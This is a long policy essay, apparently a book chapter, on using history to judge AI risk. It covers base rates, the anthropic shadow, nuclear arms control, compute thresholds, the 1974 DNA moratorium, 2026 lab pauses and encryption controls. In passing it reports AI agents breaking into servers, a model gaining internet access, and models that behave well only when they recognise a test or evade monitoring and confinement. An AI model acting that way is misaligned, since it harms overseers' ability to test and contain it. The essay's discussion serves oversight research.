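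Knowing whether the risk is 2% or 6% is not enough to decide what to do. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and that safety rules would cut the risk by a tenth but delay the benefits of AI by a year. If the risk is 2%, the rules save 1.6 million lives on average (0.2% of 800 million). About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented 3% of those deaths, the delay leads to 1.8 million deaths and the rules do slightly more harm than good. If the risk is 6%, the rules save 4.8 million lives on average and are clearly worthwhile. These inputs are invented, but a real decision would need estimates of the same quantities, and the history of technology supplies only one of them.

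Neither figure is based on any evidence about AI itself. Suppose that tests of AI agents produced results five times as likely if AI was going to cause a catastrophe as if it wasn't. The chance of catastrophe would then rise from Laplace's 1/52, or about 2%, to about 9%.

### Catastrophes that nobody could have recorded

A disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, so people will never find one in their own past, however likely it was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this effect and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of such disasters.

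In their example, each period of history has a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and humanity survives an eruption only one time in ten. So each period has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of one that people survive, and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors will find eruptions in about 5 of every 55 periods, or 1 in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

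Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Imagine survivors who look back over eleven periods and find one eruption. They can compare two hypotheses, that the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11 or that it is 1 in 2:

- Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2.
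- Overall, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

One head in eleven coin tosses would favour the lower chance of heads by the same ratio, so the blind spot makes no difference, and this holds in general. Let p be the chance of an eruption and q the chance of surviving one. A particular history of n periods with k eruptions, all of which people survived, has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏqᵏ. The factor qᵏ doesn't depend on p, so it can't favour one value of p over another.

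Thomas compares the mistake to a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none died young of a heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas argues that humanity's survival is also evidence of low risk. A Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth could infer this from Earth's history, and people on Earth have essentially the same evidence.

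By contrast, Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, treats the anthropic shadow as real and infers that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so small human actions could trigger it. Thomas also relies on a disputed view about whether the number of people who ever exist should affect estimates of risk. Still, Thomas's treatment of the volcano example is convincing, and people who use a clean record to argue that AI is safe can reasonably set the anthropic shadow objection aside.

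The short record is a bigger problem for this argument. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. If it were higher, our species would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting its 200,000 years. They add that our survival gives no similar guarantee about risks our ancestors didn't face. Applied to the roughly 80 years since the first nuclear weapons, the same calculation rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35. Experience with AI agents covers only a few years.

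### What the argument gets right

People do overestimate dangers that are easy to picture, and AI taking over the world has been the plot of many films. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares fears about AI to the fear of witches, which many educated people shared. The witch trials show that expert agreement can be worthless and that a panic can kill. But nobody ever had good evidence that a witch had harmed anyone by magic, whereas AI agents have broken into real companies' servers.

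An alarm is easier to dismiss once we know why similar ones failed. Thomas Malthus warned in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. He was wrong about the following centuries because harvests grew enormously and birth rates eventually fell. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* notes that farmers can already feed the 10.5 billion people expected at the population's peak. That is a good reason to doubt new predictions of mass starvation, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system will follow instructions.

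Some fears can also be checked directly, without appealing to earlier false alarms. In the late 1990s, people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might set off a process that destroyed the planet. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* recounts how this fear led to a detailed technical report. The physicists reasoned partly from cosmic rays, which have been causing comparable collisions in nature for billions of years.

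Cochrane is also right that early restrictions can do harm. He says that China banned ocean voyages in 1430 out of fear of social change, but the emperor ordered the last great voyage that year, and historians usually also blame the fleet's cost and threats on the northern border for the end of the voyages. Nuclear power is a much better example. Coal replaced much of the electricity from the reactors that Germany shut down after 2011, and in 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. These deaths attract little attention because nobody can tell which deaths the pollution caused.

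*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the belief that fast technological change requires equally fast lawmaking "often wrong". Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, thinks existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate for AI. As with the internet's rules, this does not account for harms that courts cannot undo.

Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* puts the burden of proof on "the would-be regulator". Its subject is communication, where the danger of censorship makes this a sensible rule. The precautionary principle, in its strict form, puts the burden on the inventor, who must show that a product is safe before selling it. Applied to everything, it would have stopped many useful inventions, since nobody can prove that a new product is harmless.

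Neither rule suits every case, because the amount of proof needed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A precaution is worth taking if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance of that harm, is greater than the loss the precaution causes. If that loss is a twentieth of the harm, the precaution is worthwhile even when nine out of ten such alarms are false. Requiring companies to test their most capable models and report serious incidents is fairly cheap and easy to reverse, so it needs only modest evidence of danger. A permanent ban on superintelligence could mean giving up far more, so its supporters should have to provide much stronger evidence. But a company can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download, so it is reasonable to ask the company for evidence of safety before release.

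## Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the case for strict control

People who want strict control of AI also argue from history, usually that of nuclear technology, and their comparisons have to pass the same tests. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Röhrlich recalls that Altman's 2023 Senate testimony cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a precedent for regulating AI. Hundreds of experts have also signed a statement that puts the control of AI on a level with preventing nuclear war. The case for international control needs three premises:

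1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nuclear technology could too, but inspections and treaties contained it.
3. The conditions that made inspections and treaties work for nuclear technology also hold for AI.
4. So governments should put AI under international inspection and treaty.

People usually make this comparison to raise alarm, but it also implies that governments have already brought one very dangerous technology under control. If that is only partly true, the comparison makes controlling AI look easier than it is.

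### What scholars take from the nuclear case

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They deal with four problem areas:

- the early development of the technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence;
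- international institutions and agreements, such as an IAEA for AI;
- domestic safety rules, such as those for nuclear power stations.

Hatz finds the works on domestic safety the most optimistic, and a country has the advantage of being able to adopt the rules they propose without a treaty. One proposed rule would require developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. Another idea comes from nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance or a government guarantee. But while engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, AI developers have no comparable records for loss of control.

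The review also records the main criticisms of the comparison. AI has uses across the economy, while a nuclear weapon has one. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions do. People also don't agree about the danger of AI as they supposedly did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Röhrlich considers this last contrast too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they couldn't stop the weapons from spreading, and it took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority.

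Hatz accepts that the differences are large but argues that the comparison can still inform policy, because three of its uses don't depend on close similarity. It provides concepts for analysing rivalry between states, helps policymakers avoid approaches that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. For example, the concept of mutual assured destruction led to a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter any country from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence.

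Hatz is right about the concepts and the radical proposals, but neither is evidence that a proposal would work. Warnings do depend on similarity. The failure of a plan in 1946 is a lesson for AI only if governments today have the same reasons to reject such a plan as the Soviet Union had then. The number of works is also weak evidence that the comparison is useful, since Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history for insights about AI, and scholars who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such works.

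### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a report for the US State Department proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production. This would have made inspection fairly simple, because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment, so it needed the Soviet Union's help.

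Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He opened by calling the decision "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It tested its own bomb in 1949, and in 1952 the UN dissolved the commission that had debated the plan.

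Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the failure to growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. According to another study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. These explanations are compatible. Stalin had already ordered a full-scale bomb project in August 1945, so he might have rejected even a fairer plan.

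People draw different lessons from this failure, and nobody can test which is right by rerunning 1946 with a different plan. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, but it calls giving up such power "largely symbolic". That description is hard to accept, because inspectors who could see what runs in a country's data centres might learn commercial and military secrets.

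### What the treaties achieved

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it was founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

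In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but so are American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes. Inspectors also missed a secret enrichment programme in Iraq. They regularly visited the country's declared sites in the 1980s, but discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

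The treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. The number of warheads in the world rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, but deterrence and luck may explain that just as well as the treaties do. The second premise is therefore true of the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but doubtful for the nuclear danger as a whole.

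A non-proliferation treaty for AI would therefore mainly address misuse by countries and groups that don't yet have the most capable models, rather than misalignment in a leading company's own systems.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a closer precedent for limits on a technology's leading developers, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to restrict their own tests. It banned all tests except those underground. The signatories then tested underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty.

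### Uranium, model files and chips

By the IAEA's rule of thumb, a simple nuclear weapon needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Producing either requires large plants, and dust from an enrichment plant can reveal what it has been making. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs during the Second World War, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to produce the material.

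A stolen AI model is more like a finished weapon than a design. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats how easily AI spreads as the key difference between it and nuclear technology. The thief still needs chips to run the model, which is one reason many proposals for controlling AI focus on chips.

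| | Fissile material | Model file | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Slow and expensive | Almost free | Needs very advanced factories |
| Detecting it from outside | Possible, from radiation and traces | Very difficult | Difficult for one chip, easier for a large data centre |
| Amount needed | Limited by physics | One copy | Falls as methods improve |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly power and research | Very many | Very many |

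Some critics add that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and military use, but Röhrlich argues that most crises over nuclear proliferation were disputes about where that line was. Power stations usually need uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons normally use about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Governments had to negotiate the limits, and they adopted safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

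Being able to measure enrichment still gives nuclear inspectors an advantage, since uranium, unlike an AI agent, can't recognise a test or get past the barriers meant to confine it.

### How long computing power can serve as a control point

Chips resemble fissile material in that only a few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model requires a great many. According to one work on arms control that Hatz reviewed, verification could become manageable if it focuses on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

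Laws often use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models to regulate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, and the data centre would draw about 40 megawatts, so it would be fairly hard to hide.

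But many leading models now need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that this was true of most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's data on how its training has improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and credits rapid progress in methods.

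The figure alarmed some people who favour international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption fails if clusters smaller than the ones being watched can also use those advances.

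A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan was describing most Claude models, not all, and the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that if one of those had needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations, newer methods might cut this to about 10²⁶, which is still a large training run. His reply is sound for the most capable current models, but the computing needed to match them keeps falling. Suppose it fell by two-thirds each year. After three years, 1,100 chips could do what had taken 29,000, and a data centre of that size is easy to overlook.

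Running a model is getting cheaper too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

That calculation relies on benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, not dangerous tasks. Part of the fall in price may come from competition, since companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. Two years after a model first reaches a given score, the price of matching that score is falling only 4.7-fold a year. The estimate also covers the price of using models, not of training them, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how fast the 10²⁶ line will become outdated. Still, it suggests that limiting access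 to chips would restrict what people can do with a stolen model for only a few years.

Inspectors could instead track all of a company's computing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times the estimated cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload so that auditors can check what share of computing goes to making models more capable. In their example of a slowdown, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

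This resembles nuclear accounting, in which inspectors track all of a country's declared material. It has the same weakness that Iraq exploited, because auditors can't check a data centre they don't know about. Computing power is therefore a workable control point for companies at the frontier, but a much weaker one for those a few years behind. Researchers at RAND have argued that whether the nuclear model suits AI may depend on how the technology develops.

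### Arms races and protection for the leaders

Critics charge that comparing AI to nuclear weapons encourages governments to race. Nuclear history includes not only the treaties but also the Manhattan Project, and some people have called for a similar government effort to build advanced AI. Most scholars in Hatz's review reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Many prefer "technology race" and apply "arms race" only to military uses.

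Avoiding the nuclear comparison doesn't remove the danger of a race. In one model in the review, work on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging rivals to deploy less mature systems sooner, and races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. But governments have reasons to compete whatever comparison they use. Trump, for example, stressed America's lead over China while comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. No experiment has shown that the nuclear comparison makes leaders more willing to race, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

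Another criticism is that the comparison protects whoever is already ahead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Röhrlich argues that regulating a technology is always partly a claim to lead it, and that Eisenhower's proposal was also meant to make nuclear development look legitimate. Licensing could similarly benefit large AI companies, which could easily afford a licence whose cost might ruin a small firm.

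Supporters of control can reply that a proposal isn't wrong just because someone profits from it. Bengio, who doesn't run one of the leading AI companies, also wants licensing. A high computing threshold would exempt small firms, but given Kaplan's figures, this is harder to do, because a threshold low enough to cover efficient models would also cover more small developers.

Sharing the benefits could make control fairer between countries. The Chips for Peace proposal would do this for AI, following the model of Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". That precedent is mixed, though. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

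### The pause on recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering offers a precedent for control begun by scientists rather than governments. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Nobody had fallen ill from such work, and the scientists didn't know whether anyone would.

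In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if its precautions matched its estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

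The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. Researchers had tested the feared dangers, for example by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strictest requirements, and in 1982 human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale.

People who want a pause in AI development can fairly cite this case to show that a pause need not become a permanent ban. It is weaker evidence that pauses prevent disasters, because the experiments turned out to be less dangerous than feared and might have done no harm even without the rules.

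The pause was also easier because the field was small, most of the American researchers depended on public grants, and there was hardly any industry yet. Even so, some researchers ignored it. The Soviet Union had recently set up a secret biological weapons organisation, Biopreparat, and Soviet scientists carried out recombinant DNA experiments during the pause.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed work on new models in 2026. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

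| | 1974 moratorium | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that stopped | Two kinds of experiment | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
| Reason | Possible dangers, no incident | A model gained internet access | Better security and alignment, no incident |
| Length | About seven months | 11 days | At least six weeks |
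| Participants | Most researchers in the field | One company | One company |

OpenAI's pause gave the company time to fix a known problem, much like grounding an aircraft after a fault, and training now runs without live internet access. Anthropic's pause is more like the 1974 moratorium because it came before any particular accident. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

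A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal is closer to Asilomar, where scientists agreed on precautions for the whole field.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but pointed out that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could push companies to do more of this training, much as the test ban pushed nuclear testing underground.

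Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to developing new models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. Evaluators could report a company that broke its commitments, but they could not cut off its funding the way the NIH could for a laboratory that ignored its rules.

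## Testing and combining comparisons

Every comparison between AI and an earlier technology is inaccurate in some respect, so one could stop making them. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, came close to recommending this in 2024. He objected mainly to alarming comparisons, such as those with an alien species, an engineered virus or nuclear war. He accepted that these can help explain an idea, but thought people keep mistaking them for arguments, often as the speaker intends.

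### Whether to give up analogies

Barnett mainly objects that an analogy suggests the speaker has a detailed model of how AI behaves, when nobody has defended such a model. In an interview, Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between developing AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He argued that the chimpanzee comparison shows that a badly aligned AI is possible, but not that it is likely. He also saw a double standard, because people who worry about AI are quick to explain why it isn't like a toaster or Google Maps.

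Barnett wanted direct arguments about AI instead. He expected companies to train AI on human culture, shape it to do human jobs, and inspect and select it throughout, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. One reader replied that this was no improvement. Nobody can examine AI systems that don't exist yet, the reader argued, so Barnett was relying on informal judgement too, and with an analogy, people can at least see which case the argument depends on.

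The reply is right that reasoning about a new thing has to start from known things, but its argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Researchers can now answer some questions about AI agents by experiment, as Anthropic did when it restarted its models partway through their attacks and changed the evidence. (The results also count against Barnett's expectation that engineers would determine AI's behaviour directly.) Comparisons are still hard to avoid when discussing systems that nobody has built and how governments and companies will respond to them.

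Even comparing AI with retrievers and chimpanzees can lead to a useful question that researchers can study. Retrievers are gentle largely because breeders kept choosing gentle dogs, and nobody did this with chimpanzees. AI developers also select for good behaviour, but a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. The better comparison therefore depends on whether the selection also works outside tests.

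*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, a 2023 essay on the blog *Windows on Theory*, takes a middle position. It accepts claims that one aspect of AI is like something else, but not that AI as a whole is. Some metaphors also make predictions that people can check. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch words together without reference to meaning. If the metaphor holds, a model that is slightly better at predicting text should be slightly better at everything. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was 13 times as large as another but only slightly better at predicting text, typically giving the correct next piece of text a probability of 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller version. Yet the larger version got 94% of three-digit subtractions right, and the smaller one only 9%.

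The essay's author prefers a comparison with human learning, but that comparison has had problems too. It suggests that models should learn much better from material arranged from easy to hard, and the author had seen no convincing evidence that they do.

### Forecasting with structured analogies

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied only on a comparison with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

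Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, use this case to show how people stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. They propose a procedure in five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know similar cases.
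3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists the similarities and differences, rates each analogy from 0 to 10, and notes which outcome on the list it points to.
5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy.

One expert, asked about a hostile takeover bid, listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). Each case pointed to a different outcome. The rule gave the bank takeover's outcome, in which the bid succeeds at about the original price.

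Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that experts might recognise.

| Forecasts | Correct (average over the conflicts) | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies | 46% | 97 |
| Structured, with one analogy | 38% | 53 |
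| Structured, with two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Structured, with two or more and direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured forecasts did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The 60% figure is much less certain than the others because it is based on fewer than three forecasts per conflict. The experts weren't randomly assigned, and those who could recall two good cases may have known more about the problem. Years of experience don't explain the result, though, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

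The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the analogies. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Forecasts that counted all of an expert's analogies, or weighted them by similarity, were right 39% to 40% of the time, compared with 46% for forecasts that used only the closest one. That fits the argument that a long list of cases adds little, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

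All of this evidence concerns conflicts between people, not technologies. The experts chose among three to six possible outcomes, and many had been through a similar dispute themselves, whereas nobody has lived through the arrival of machines that do AI research. The method may help to forecast whether rival companies will keep to a voluntary limit, which resembles the disputes in the test, but there is no evidence that it can forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

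### Likenesses, differences and reference classes

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and Ernest May developed a simpler method for officials. According to Silberzahn & Jones' *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011), an official lists the similarities between a past case and the present, then the differences, then what each implies for the decision, and repeats this for several past cases. Listing the differences guards against relying on a case that fits poorly, and using several cases addresses Walton's question about similar cases that turned out differently.

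One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that experts linked to the pandemic of 1918, and President Gerald Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. No epidemic came, and officials stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations, because of reports that the vaccine could cause paralysis.

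The 1976 virus resembled the 1918 one in that it appeared to belong to the same family and had killed a healthy young man. But doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918, and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond the base. With no known spread, there was reason to make the vaccine and store it until the virus spread. The comparison with 1918 justified preparing, but it supported vaccinating everyone at once much less strongly.

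There is little evidence on whether such methods improve AI policy. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 12 business leaders, former members of Congress and other participants discussed AI using three historical case studies. The organisers thought the history made the discussion more realistic, but they hadn't designed the workshop to measure this.

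A forecaster with many past cases can look at how often each outcome occurred instead of relying on a single analogy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a school curriculum with a team that expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When he asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done, the colleague said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years.

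But every case belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be much more common in some than in others. This is the reference-class problem, which the logician John Venn described in the nineteenth century. AI is a software product, a general-purpose technology and something that armed forces want. Software products have almost never caused a catastrophe, while technologies that armed forces want have a much worse record. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but no earlier technology both chose its own steps and helped to design its successors. Any class that includes earlier technologies therefore leaves out a feature that may matter.

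It often helps to separate questions about AI itself from questions about the institutions that will deal with it. Nobody has a good estimate of how often AI causes catastrophes, but one could count how often Congress has amended a technology law within five years, or how often companies have kept voluntary safety promises. Comparisons with the past are usually more reliable for institutions than for the technology, because the same institutions will deal with AI.

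### RAND's comparison of four technologies

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report, Vermeer (2024) compared four earlier technologies and asked under what conditions each would be a good model for AI. The last column of the table, which is not from Vermeer, gives the position in late 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | AI in 2026 |
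|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | High at the frontier, falling behind it |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not model files |

Vermeer describes three scenarios. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor, a system of governance like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer warns against the aggressive controls once used on encryption and prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies build agreement on rules.

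This approach is useful because it turns a dispute about which comparison is right into questions about cost, risk and control. The answers can differ between AI systems and change over time. The computing power needed to match a given model keeps falling, so a capability that starts in the nuclear scenario can move towards the low-barrier one.

Vermeer's advice for that last scenario is less convincing. Genetic engineering nearly always involves cell cultures or human subjects, which, as Vermeer notes, strict laws already cover. Cheap AI on ordinary computers would lack this critical control point. Even with that control point, agreement among scientists did not stop a Chinese researcher who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The work broke Chinese rules, and other researchers had known about it. The table also lists genetic engineering as having no military use, despite the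 Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

None of the four technologies chooses its own steps, so the scenarios are mostly about who can obtain AI and what they might do with it. They are less useful for thinking about a company that has lost control of its own agent.

### What happened to controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a government matter until the 1970s, when academics, some with public funding, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them.

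Vermeer recounts that the agency first tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, then invoked arms export rules against a scientific symposium. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, it began talks with universities in 1979. The two sides agreed that some research needed a security review and that the reviews should have limits. The arrangement worked reasonably well for a time.

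The agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. The government still treated it as a munition, and companies generally couldn't export products with strong encryption unless they set aside a key that the authorities could obtain. For much of the 1990s, the usual limit for exported software was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a billion values a second could try them all in 18 minutes, but trying every value of a 128-bit key would take it far longer than the age of the universe.

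People abroad got strong encryption despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread overseas. Volunteers in Europe later scanned its code from printed books, which the rules did not cover. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. The government dropped most of the controls around 2000, after several court cases about free speech.

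Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but not among the determined users who worried the government most. The controls also cost American companies sales and left security flaws behind. Software makers had built in weak "export-grade" options, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make some modern websites and browsers use them.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The order included foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone.

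This order could work where the controls on PGP could not, because Anthropic could switch off the computers running the models. A model that anyone can download is much more like PGP. Encryption also mostly protects its users, so restricting it made many people less safe. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so the effect of restricting it depends on which side uses it better.

### Three bills on the most advanced models

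In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff argued that social media had shown what happens when Congress lets technology companies regulate themselves. His MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

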